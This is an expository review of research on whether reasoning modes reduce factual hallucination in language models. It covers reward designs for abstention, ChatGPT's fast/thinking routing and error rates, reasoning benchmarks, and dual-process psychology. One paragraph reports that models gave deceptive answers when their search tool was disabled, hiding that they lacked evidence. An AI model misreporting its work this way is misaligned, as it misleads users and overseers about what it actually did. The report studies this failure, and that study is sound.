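*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how thinking changes factual answers. It tested Qwen3 models, including the 8B model, on TriviaQA from memory and compared their answers to each question with and without a reasoning trace.

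| | Slow answer right | Slow answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fast answer right | 44.68% | 7.50% (overturned) |
| Fast answer wrong | 11.74% (corrected) | 36.08% |

Always answering fast therefore scores $44.68 + 7.50 = 52.18\%$, and always thinking scores $44.68 + 11.74 = 56.42\%$. A perfect switch would be right whenever either mode was, so it would score $44.68 + 7.50 + 11.74 = 63.92\%$. Always thinking gains 4.24 points over always answering fast, and a perfect switch would add another 7.50.

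One of the overturned answers was about which country administers Christmas Island. The model correctly answered Australia in fast mode, but in slow mode it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues report that such traces often contain phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

The table below shows the results of the same calculation for other models and tests, in percent. PopQA contains questions about people and works, many of them obscure.

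| Model and test | Corrected | Overturned | Always fast | Always slow | Perfect switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, TriviaQA | 12.32 | 5.38 | 24.70 | 31.64 | 37.02 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | 11.74 | 7.50 | 52.18 | 56.42 | 63.92 |
| 32B, TriviaQA | 10.22 | 6.27 | 61.19 | 65.14 | 71.41 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | 9.42 | 8.12 | 38.65 | 39.95 | 48.07 |
| 8B, PopQA | 7.07 | 4.56 | 22.13 | 24.64 | 29.20 |
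| 8B, GSM8K | 5.99 | 0.88 | 89.99 | 95.10 | 95.98 |

Larger models don't close the gap between always thinking and switching perfectly between modes. With 32 billion parameters, a perfect switch would still score 6.27 points higher, a wider gap than with 1.7 billion. Thinking overturns a smaller share of correct fast answers in larger models (22% for the 1.7B model, 14% for the 8B and 10% for the 32B), but larger models have more of these answers to lose.

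On GSM8K, thinking corrected nearly seven wrong answers for each right one it overturned, while on Natural Questions it corrected and overturned about the same number. Results from mathematics are therefore a poor guide to how a slow path will affect accuracy on factual questions.

No real switch could reach these ceilings, because some of the disagreement between modes comes from randomness in how the models chose their tokens. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in each mode, independent runs in the two modes would differ half the time, and a perfect switch would score 75% even though neither mode was better. Two fast runs of the same model would also disagree on some questions, but the published tables don't show how many.

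### MARGO: judging slow answers against fast ones

Wang and colleagues' training method, MARGO, doesn't teach the model to choose a mode. It uses the fast answers to improve the slow ones. It builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training compares every attempt with the group's average:

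$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A correct answer gets a reward $r$ of 1 and any other answer gets −1, and correct formatting adds 0.05. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

In ordinary GRPO for a reasoning model, every attempt includes a trace, so a slow answer competes only with other slow answers. MARGO's groups contain six slow attempts and two fast ones. Let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ be the average rewards with and without thinking, and $\alpha$ the share of slow attempts, here 0.75. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the expected score of a slow attempt is

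$$A^T \propto (r - \mu_T) + (1-\alpha)(\mu_T - \mu_N).$$

The first term compares the attempt with other slow ones. The second is negative when thinking does worse than answering directly. Suppose three of the six slow attempts are right. In a slow-only group with the same success rate, right answers would score +1 and wrong ones −1. If both fast attempts are also right, the scores become +0.75 and −1.25, so training discourages the wrong slow attempts more strongly. If both fast attempts are wrong, the scores are +1.25 and −0.75, so training reinforces the right slow attempts more strongly. When all the slow attempts fail, a slow-only group would have identical rewards and provide no training signal, but two right fast answers in a mixed group would provide one.

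This explanation is incomplete. The prompt fixes the mode, so training can't move the model from slow answers to fast ones. It can only make some traces more likely than others. Subtracting 0.25 from the score of every slow attempt at a question doesn't change their order, and in this family of methods such a constant largely cancels out of the average update. The mixed groups may work instead because dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts, or because the fast attempts train weights that the slow mode also uses. An experiment that trained both modes but compared each attempt only with others in its own mode would help to separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues didn't include one in their comparisons.

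They trained on TriviaQA questions where one mode was much more accurate than the other, which left 5,721 of 76,523 questions for the 8B model. All the trained methods used the same questions. The table gives average accuracy on six closed-book tests: SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and HotpotQA.

| Method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never think | 20.29 | 25.72 |
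| Always think | 22.81 | 27.59 |
| Classifier that reads the question and picks a mode | 21.49 | 26.63 |
| Mode selection learned as in AdaptThink | 22.94 | 27.64 |
| Ordinary GRPO with slow attempts only | 23.31 | 27.92 |
| MARGO | 25.49 | 29.57 |

Choosing a mode for each question helped little. For the 8B model, the classifier scored about a point lower than always thinking, and learned mode selection scored 0.05 points higher. That gain is doubtful because the main results give always thinking a PopQA score of 23.71%, while the transition figures imply 24.64%. With the higher figure, always thinking would average 27.75%, which is higher than learned mode selection.

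MARGO gained almost two points by improving the slow answers, and on the 4B model it reduced the number of correct fast answers that thinking overturned. It saves no computation, since the model still writes a trace every time, and the 8B model's responses became slightly longer. These results don't rule out a better way to choose between modes, because both mode-selection methods had to decide from the question alone, while a controller such as IDPR can also use the fast answer.

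MARGO depends heavily on its choice of training questions. When trained on 5,660 random questions, the 4B model averaged about 22.9%, practically the same as with no training. More than a third of the 8B model's total gain came from one test, SimpleQA Verified, where accuracy rose from 4.6% to 9.0%. Accuracy on the full SimpleQA, from which that test's questions come, rose by only 0.8 points.

Wang and colleagues' data can't show that every overturned answer is a hallucination, as they claim. Their judge model sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and they count the last two as wrong, so a right answer that thinking turns into "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. This could matter a good deal, since Qwen3-8B declined two thirds of SimpleQA questions with thinking on when Zhao and colleagues invited it to abstain. The judge does compare meanings, so it should avoid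 marking right answers wrong because of their wording, a problem with exact matching that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns about.

MARGO's reward also treats an abstention like a falsehood, which encourages guessing, so the model's hallucination rate could have risen along with its accuracy.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of treating abstentions differently from wrong answers in training. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared it with a two-way reward that gave abstentions −1, as MARGO does. They trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B are below.

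| Setting and training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, no training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| From memory, two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| From memory, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| With retrieval, no training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| With retrieval, two-way reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| With retrieval, three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

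When the model answered from memory, the two-way reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points and false answers by 10.2. The three-way reward cut false answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point. Much of the drop in false answers came from abstention, but the answers the model still gave were also more reliable, with 40% wrong compared with 62% before training. Qwen2.5-7B lost more accuracy, going from 22.7% to 18.6% correct, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

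The three-way reward works because GRPO compares attempts at the same question. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gives one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.5. Subtracting it gives the right answer a score of 1.5, each abstention 0.5 and each wrong answer −0.5, before scaling. If right answers outnumbered wrong ones, the average would be positive and abstentions would score below zero. The model learns to abstain when its answers are more often wrong than right, which matches the 50% threshold that Kalai and colleagues derive for a one-point penalty.

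Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG with retrieval. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%. They conclude that a reward of zero is best, but they score models by right answers minus wrong ones, which gives abstentions no value. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with the higher reward would score better.

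An alternative to reinforcement learning is to find questions that a model never gets right and train it to reply "I don't know" to them. In Wei and colleagues' tests, this training sometimes hurt performance on other tasks. A Llama model trained this way abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The three-way reward raised accuracy on the same problems to 84.6%.

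Other researchers have had trouble with fixed three-way rewards. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always earns the highest reward in these groups, so the model may end up declining every question. KARL therefore trains first for accuracy and adjusts abstention afterwards. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward an abstention when none of the sampled chains of reasoning reaches the right answer. They report that a proxy for hallucination fell by 58–72% while the models still attempted 86–91% of questions, though the tests covered mathematics and common sense rather than obscure facts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss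 of performance, particularly in larger models.

Search agents can also learn to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) added unanswerable questions to an agent's training, with the results below. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Unanswerable questions in training | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 0.5 | 52.3 |
| 10% | 48.3 | 6.0 | 45.7 |
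| 20% | 42.5 | 29.3 | 28.2 |
| 30% | 30.5 | 52.2 | 17.3 |

A small proportion improved every measure. Raising the proportion from 20% to 30% removed about 11 wrong answers and 12 right ones per hundred questions, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

All of these methods reward or penalize the final answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds a reward for each sentence of the trace that is backed by the supplied evidence, which could discourage the invented support that Zhao and colleagues found in long traces. Long answers need a more complicated reward, because a model rewarded only for the share of its statements that are true can do well by writing less, or by writing accurate details that don't address the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports both problems, and its training method also rewards detail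 and relevance.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that a model trained to abstain has a single, fixed answer rate, whereas a system that abstains below a confidence threshold can be stricter for medical questions than for pub quizzes. The study compared the two approaches on an equal basis and found that the trained models' advantage came from better answers rather than from better decisions about when to abstain.

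## Factual errors in commercial assistants, by mode

The most widely used fast-then-slow systems are commercial assistants. ChatGPT alone has about a billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI has published less about how ChatGPT switches modes than academic groups publish about their own systems, and it rarely reports error rates for both quick and slow answers to the same question. Outside researchers have supplied some of this missing information through controlled tests.

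### From a router to a slider

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT used two main models. A fast one, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, and a router sent the harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists three signals used to keep training the router: when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Only the last depends on whether an answer is true. A user who believes a confident falsehood has no reason to switch to the reasoning model, so data on manual switching misses many of the errors that the reasoning model ought to catch.

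OpenAI did not explain how it measured correctness or how much weight it gave that measure. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article on the launch, lists the router's architecture and training data as undisclosed. The system card also omits how many questions went to each model and how often the fast model was wrong on the questions it answered. For PRIME, those two figures showed that most errors were on questions that never reached the slow path.

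Some users disliked the router. OpenAI soon added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes beside the automatic one (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*), although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most people to stay with "Auto". By March 2026 the automatic option had moved to a "Configure" menu, and The Decoder wrote that many users had found the routing opaque. With GPT-5.5, Instant mode could still pass a request to Thinking mode. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might not show a trace when the reasoning was brief, so users couldn't always tell which mode had produced an answer.

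In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both instant and slower answers, with a slider to set how much it thinks. On September 14, it stopped automatically switching those subscribers from Instant to Thinking, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which give no reason. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes, and OpenAI still refers business and education customers to separate pages on automatic switching.

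Individual subscribers now mostly use their own judgement to decide when to escalate to slow reasoning. They have an advantage over the router because they can read the fast answer first. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, which makes a false one hard to recognise.

Since October 2026, GPT-6 Sol has powered every setting from Instant to Extra High on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, while the Pro setting uses GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes Medium only as standard thinking and High as extended thinking. GPT-6.1 Sol offers developers five effort levels, from low to max, with medium as the default. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are available to developers and in ChatGPT's Work and Codex tools but not in ordinary chats, as AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Models Explained* notes. The model ends its own reasoning,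 so the length of a trace can vary between questions at the same effort level.

GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and then add what it finds. A user may therefore read the first part of an answer, and perhaps act on it, before the model has found evidence against it. OpenAI describes the later text as additional findings and doesn't mention how the model corrects errors in the earlier text.

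### Error rates for GPT-5, with and without the web

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 cover all four combinations of quick or thinking and web or no web, but they come from different tests.

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Quick (gpt-5-main) | SimpleQA: wrong on 47% of questions | Real ChatGPT prompts: share of claims with an error 26% lower than GPT-4o's |
| Thinking (gpt-5-thinking) | SimpleQA: wrong on 40% of questions; long answers: less than a fifth of o3's errors | Real ChatGPT prompts: share of claims with an error 65% lower than o3's; long answers: less than a fifth of o3's errors |

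SimpleQA is the only one of these tests for which OpenAI reports absolute rates for both modes in its text. The last three columns below are calculated from the first two, assuming that those two are shares of all questions.

| Model, no web | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong, as a share of answered (%) | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
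| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 | 51 | 87 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42 | 89 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 | 33 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 46 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 | 99 |

The thinking model gave nine more right answers per hundred questions than the fast one and seven fewer wrong ones. Its answers were more reliable even though it abstained slightly less. The advantage disappears in the last column, which uses AA-Omniscience's denominator and so counts only the questions each model failed to answer correctly. The thinking model had fewer of these, but both models gave wrong answers to nearly all of them instead of abstaining.

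ChatGPT switched to smaller versions of gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking when users reached their usage limits. On SimpleQA, moving from gpt-5-thinking to its mini version would cut false answers from 40% to 26% and right answers from 55% to 22%. If each right answer earns a point and each false answer loses one, gpt-5-thinking scores 15 per 100 questions, gpt-5-main −1 and the mini model −4. The mini model has the lowest hallucination rate of the three but also the lowest score.

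For the test with web search, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a grading model with web access look for errors. Humans agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. Because OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3, the reductions don't directly show the gap between the two modes. If GPT-4o and o3 had equal error rates, gpt-5-main would make about twice as many errors per claim as gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also counted responses with at least one major error, and found 44% fewer for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o and 78% fewer for gpt-5-thinking than for o3.

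The long-answer tests, LongFact and FActScore, require detailed accounts of people, places and concepts. OpenAI used o3 to list the claims in each response and check them in batches of ten with a browser. o3 therefore graded its own answers as well as its successor's, although the browser should limit any bias. OpenAI ran these tests on its thinking models, with browsing on and off, but not on gpt-5-main, so the results can't show what thinking adds.

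Web access creates a further risk when the search tool fails. When OpenAI disabled or broke a browsing tool, o3 gave deceptive responses 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar cases and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish a task. In a newer test, the search tool is missing and a model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the problem. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). More thinking therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will admit it had no evidence.

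### Newer figures

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on financial, medical and legal prompts that require factual detail. Responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI doesn't state how often GPT-5.5 Instant made errors or how much thinking the new models did in this test.

Some of the improvement may come from shorter answers. OpenAI had also tuned GPT-5.6 Sol to leave out unnecessary detail, and a response with fewer claims has fewer chances to include a false one. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a response with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing an error, and one with 10 claims has an 18% chance. Halving the number of claims cuts the chance of an error by 45% without making any claim more reliable. Users may still be better off, because the shorter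 answer exposes them to fewer falsehoods.

The GPT-6 Astra system card reports a test on old ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured how often a model's response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, particularly at very low reasoning settings. This suggests that the quick mode's accuracy is getting closer to the slow mode's, in which case switching to the slow mode would correct fewer errors.

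OpenAI warns that the error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use. The comparison between models may also be uneven, because the test uses conversations chosen for an earlier model's errors. A model whose own errors helped select them starts at a disadvantage. Users can flag only the errors they notice.

### Comparing modes fairly

According to Yu and colleagues, a fair test of reasoning at answer time must use the same weights, questions, evaluator and settings, apart from the setting under study. The SimpleQA comparison between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking uses two models with different weights and training, so any part of the seven-point gap could come from the training. Zhao and colleagues' closed-book tests of GPT-5 at several effort levels are better evidence of the effect of reasoning. Now that one model covers most of ChatGPT's settings, OpenAI could run the same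 kind of comparison on real conversations.

Error rates from ordinary use have the same problem as PRIME's results on Amboss, since each mode gets different questions. If people send 80 easy questions to the fast mode, which gets 5% wrong, and 20 hard ones to the slow mode, which gets 20% wrong, the slow mode's error rate is four times the fast mode's. But if the fast mode would have got 40% of the hard questions wrong, escalation reduced the system's errors from 12 to 8 per hundred questions, a benefit that readers can't calculate from the two published rates.

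Calculating an assistant's overall error rate requires knowing how many questions went to each mode. OpenAI's GPT-5 figures are for separate models, so they don't give the error rate for a user who let ChatGPT choose the mode automatically.

### Thinking about facts in the prompt

In *HalluWorld*, every fact a model needs is in its input, so the benchmark separates the effect of thinking from the effects of memory and search. Besides the grid world described earlier, it has 350 questions about chess positions and 529 about records of software work in a computer terminal. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, first without thinking and then with a medium amount.

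| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, all | 7.2 → 7.7 | 5.9 → 6.4 | 4.8 → 5.0 |
| Grid world, perceptual | 2.8 → 1.1 | 3.7 → 1.7 | 0.3 → 0.4 |
| Grid world, causal | 19.7 → 24.0 | 20.1 → 25.2 | 24.5 → 25.3 |
| Chess, all | 39.7 → 19.8 | 33.3 → 24.7 | 48.3 → 0.3 |
| Chess, causal | 49.0 → 44.0 | 50.0 → 48.0 | 43.0 → 1.0 |
| Terminal, all | 20.8 → 17.8 | n/a | 13.6 → 5.9 |

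Perceptual questions ask what is in the scene, such as whether a red ball is visible. Causal questions ask what will happen or why something happened, such as which tiles a rising flood will cover. In the grid world, thinking made both Claude models better at perceptual questions and worse at causal ones. The researchers suggest that a trace helps a model read the description carefully, but that a prediction gives it more chances to invent intermediate states. They haven't tested this explanation.

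Their detailed results show that the rise in causal errors isn't general. Across the six of nine causal levels in the benchmark's "hard" set, average error rates fell slightly with thinking, from about 30% to 28% for Sonnet and from 31% to 29% for Opus. Of these six, Sonnet without thinking did worst on the level where a flood puts out a fire and a notice board gives false timings, and thinking cut its error rate there from 56% to 39%. The increase must therefore come largely from the three easier levels, unless uneven numbers of questions explain it. In chess, causal errors fell for all three models.

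The effect on perception also depends on the amount of thinking. Sonnet's perceptual error rate was 2.8% at low effort, about 1% at medium and high, and 2.5% at the maximum.

GPT-5.5's chess results show how much a reasoning trace can help when an answer takes several steps. Without thinking, the model got nearly half the questions wrong, including 85% of those that required tracking captures through a long game. With thinking, it missed none of the tracking questions. Many of the errors made without thinking are more like miscalculations than false memories. Models had 256 tokens for an answer and up to 16,000 more for thinking, so without thinking they had little room to work through a position.

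Some terminal questions ask whether the record contains enough evidence to decide something. GPT-5.5 got 19.2% of these wrong without thinking, 23.1% at medium effort and 15.7% at high effort. The researchers conclude that reasoning mostly interferes with abstention, but the gap between no thinking and medium effort is only about four questions out of about 105. Sonnet made fewer errors on these questions with thinking. It is safer to conclude that thinking didn't solve the problem, since both models remained much worse at recognising missing evidence than at reading what was there.

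### Known facts and wrong answers

In real conversations, a model often has to supply the facts itself. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built TrapQA to test whether a model that gives a false answer knew the facts it needed. They paired scientists with similar Wikipedia-based profiles and had Gemini write a description that fits both, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. In a simplified example, the description is of a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, so the model should choose Enrico Fermi over Albert Einstein.

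The researchers asked 2,925 such questions with web search off. They also asked two separate questions about each pair to check whether the model knew how the deciding fact applied to each scientist. In a third condition, they put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt. The table shows each group of errors as a share of all questions. The column for known facts is calculated from the published shares.

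| Model | Thinking | Wrong (%) | Wrong although both facts known (%) | Wrong with profiles in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| | High | 6.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2 | 20.5 | 3.4 |
| | On | 10.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| | High | 10.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
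| | High | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. A model can sometimes answer those questions correctly by luck, so the true shares may be somewhat lower. Still, many of these false answers came from failing to apply a fact that the model could state when asked directly.

Thinking greatly reduced errors on known facts in two of the four models. Claude's errors on known facts fell by about 84%, and its other errors by a little more than half. This agrees with Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking mainly helps a model use what it has stored. GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, and Gemini got 19 more questions wrong with high thinking, a difference that could be chance. Gemini's error rates may also be low partly because it helped write the questions.

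Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations from training that override the deciding fact, but they can't observe those associations in commercial models. The results also contradict a simple version of this explanation, in which models favour famous names. All eight settings produced fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. Claude with low thinking, for example, was wrong 17% of the time in those cases and 34% of the time otherwise.

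The profiles made more difference than thinking. Claude got 5 of the 2,925 questions wrong with low thinking and the profiles, compared with 182 with high thinking from memory. An assistant with web search would rarely do this well, because it would have to search when needed and find the right two pages.

Noticing that an answer is wrong may be the harder part. The researchers tested whether common warning signs could separate Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its wrong ones. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Classifiers that used its hidden states scored between 0.57 and 0.66. A checker that compared both candidates with their full profiles reached 0.99, but it had been given the documents, which a fast-then-slow system would have to escalate to find.

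## The comparison with human fast and slow thinking

People also give confident wrong answers, and psychologists have studied for about fifty years when people stop to check them. Dual-process theories divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, reflective kind, and many designers of fast-then-slow systems borrowed this structure. It has worked fairly well for them, but the theories are less useful for explaining hallucination. They grew out of puzzles that contain everything needed to solve them, while answering a question about a scientist's birthday requires a fact that isn't in the question.

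### A default answer that reflection may replace

Peter Wason's selection task uses four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Only about 10% of people choose that pair. Most choose A alone or A and 3, though nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, note that psychologists often attribute this to "matching bias", an intuitive preference for the items named in the rule.

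Wason and Jonathan Evans found that people who chose the matching cards justified their choice by the logic of the task. In 1975 they proposed that one kind of process produced the choice and another produced the justification. In this early version of the theory, slow thinking mostly justified choices that fast thinking had already made.

In later "default-interventionist" theories, which include Kahneman's, a fast default answer stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Most people's immediate, default answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the pair 120. If the ball costs $b$ cents, then $b + (b + 100) = 110$, so it costs 5 cents.

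Evans and Stanovich hold this view too, but they define the two types of thinking narrowly. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever something triggers them and need little working memory (the small store in which people hold and manipulate information). Type 2 processes need working memory and let people reason about a supposition without confusing it with what they believe. Speed, consciousness and accuracy tend to differ between the types but don't define them. Both have stopped using the labels "System 1" and "System 2" because they suggest exactly two systems in the brain.

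Some of the evidence comes from asking people whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In one example, the premises are "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive," and the conclusion is "Some addictive things are not cigarettes." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if all addictive things were cigarettes. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument.

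| | Believable conclusion (%) | Unbelievable conclusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89 | 56 |
| Invalid argument | 71 | 10 |

Logic and belief both influenced the answers. Evans and Stanovich concede that two influences don't prove there are two kinds of process. They put more weight on experiments that interfere with slow thinking. When people have to answer quickly, or remember something else at the same time, their logical accuracy falls and their belief bias rises. If these demands had simply made people guess, both would have fallen.

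### How people notice that an answer is doubtful

A default-interventionist theory needs to explain what makes people intervene. In a thesis on the question, Pennycook notes that critics have faulted dual-process theorists for being unclear about this. Valerie Thompson's answer is the "feeling of rightness". According to *Instinct vs Reason*, the abstract of a talk on the idea, an intuition consists of an answer and a judgement of how right it feels.

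Researchers test this by asking participants to answer quickly, rate how right the answer feels, and then answer again after taking as long as they like to reconsider. People who feel surer of their first answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues found in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* that answers that came quickly felt more right.

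This feeling can keep people from correcting a mistake. In a version of the selection task, participants chose the matching cards faster than other cards, felt surer about them and reconsidered them less. Evans and Stanovich write that confidence discourages rethinking even on tasks where it is unrelated to accuracy. In much the same way, language models' confident errors are not escalated to slow reasoning.

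Wim De Neys and others have found that people often sense a conflict even when they give the biased answer. Brain imaging shows activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to conflict, when belief and logic lead to different answers. In another experiment, 103 participants did four kinds of reasoning task, and their first answers felt less right to them when intuition and logic conflicted. This difference was larger in people with greater cognitive capacity.

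However, a person can sense such a conflict only if they know something that counts against the intuitive answer. Somebody who has never learned any probability theory has no reason to feel uneasy about breaking its rules. Similarly, a language model whose training text never included a fact may be uncertain among several guesses, but it has no stored answer to contradict them.

### The case against two types

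Güss and Powell (2026) still count dual-process theory among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology, but it has drawn persistent criticism. Much of this criticism concerns the long lists of features that authors have attributed to each type of thinking. Fast thinking is supposedly unconscious, automatic and biased, and slow thinking conscious, controlled and correct. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul doubted that these features reliably occur together, and questioned the theories' clarity, methods and evidence.

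Evans and Stanovich agree that the features often don't occur together. Fast thinking can be right, especially when people have had a lot of practice, and slow thinking can be biased. Two other critics, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, proposed a stricter test. They pointed out that six paired features allow 64 combinations, but only two would be possible if the features aligned perfectly. Evans and Stanovich object to this test and doubt that any psychological theory could pass it.

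In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh rejected the division of thinking into two types, arguing that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control go together. The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* describes their bat-and-ball example. The answer of 10 cents is uncontrollable, because no experiment has led people to think first of 8 or 13 cents instead, but it is also intentional, because it comes to mind only if someone is trying to solve the puzzle.

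Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, replied that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that separates the types, and that current theorists had already rejected the lists of features. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, answered that a feature unrelated to any other would predict nothing. They also quoted several passages in which the same theorists describe Type 1 thinking as fast and undemanding. Melnikoff and Bargh are right that a useful theory must connect its defining feature to something else, but Evans and Stanovich do this. They predict, for instance, that a memory load will harm performance on tasks that require Type 2 thinking.

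Speed is one of the weaker points of comparison between human thinking and language model reasoning. Thompson (2018) notes that people can reason quickly from either belief or logic, which is a problem for explanations that depend on one finishing before the other.

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) keeps the distinction between intuition and deliberation but rejects two common assumptions about it. The first is exclusivity, the assumption that people can reach some answers only by deliberating. Experiments that ask for a quick answer and then a considered one count against this, because many people who end up with the right answer had already given it under time pressure. The second assumption concerns how people switch from intuition to deliberation. If intuition offered only "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, a person would have no competing answer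 to prompt deliberation. De Neys suggests instead that a problem can trigger several intuitions of different strengths. When two are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain and deliberates until one becomes clearly stronger.

This model resembles using the logit margin to decide when to switch to slow reasoning. It would miss the same errors, because a strong wrong intuition produces no uncertainty when there is no competing intuition.

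De Neys's article drew many commentaries. Dewey thinks exclusivity is coherent if it describes which process selects an answer rather than which could have produced it. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, find abundant evidence for exclusivity in research on how people judge what others are thinking. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior* argues that researchers should test which features a process has rather than assume them. An earlier commentary, *Only One?* (2013), found that Evans and Stanovich's model resembles the single-process account they oppose.

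Engineers do not need to resolve most of this dispute, because a program can have a fast stage and a slow stage whether or not the brain does. But the dispute matters when a designer assumes that the slow stage will be more accurate simply because it is slow.

### SOFAI: a default, a monitor and a price

SOFAI ("Slow and Fast AI"), a design from IBM researchers and their collaborators, closely follows the default-interventionist pattern. Brodsky's IBM newsletter article *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* describes its three parts. Fast solvers, such as language models, answer from past experience. Slow solvers often apply explicit rules step by step. A separate module for metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, decides whether to accept the fast answer.

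Francesca Rossi, who helps lead the work, told Brodsky that the fast solver always goes first. If its answer is plausible and the stakes are low, the process ends there. Otherwise the module can give the fast solver feedback and let it try again before resorting to the slow solver.

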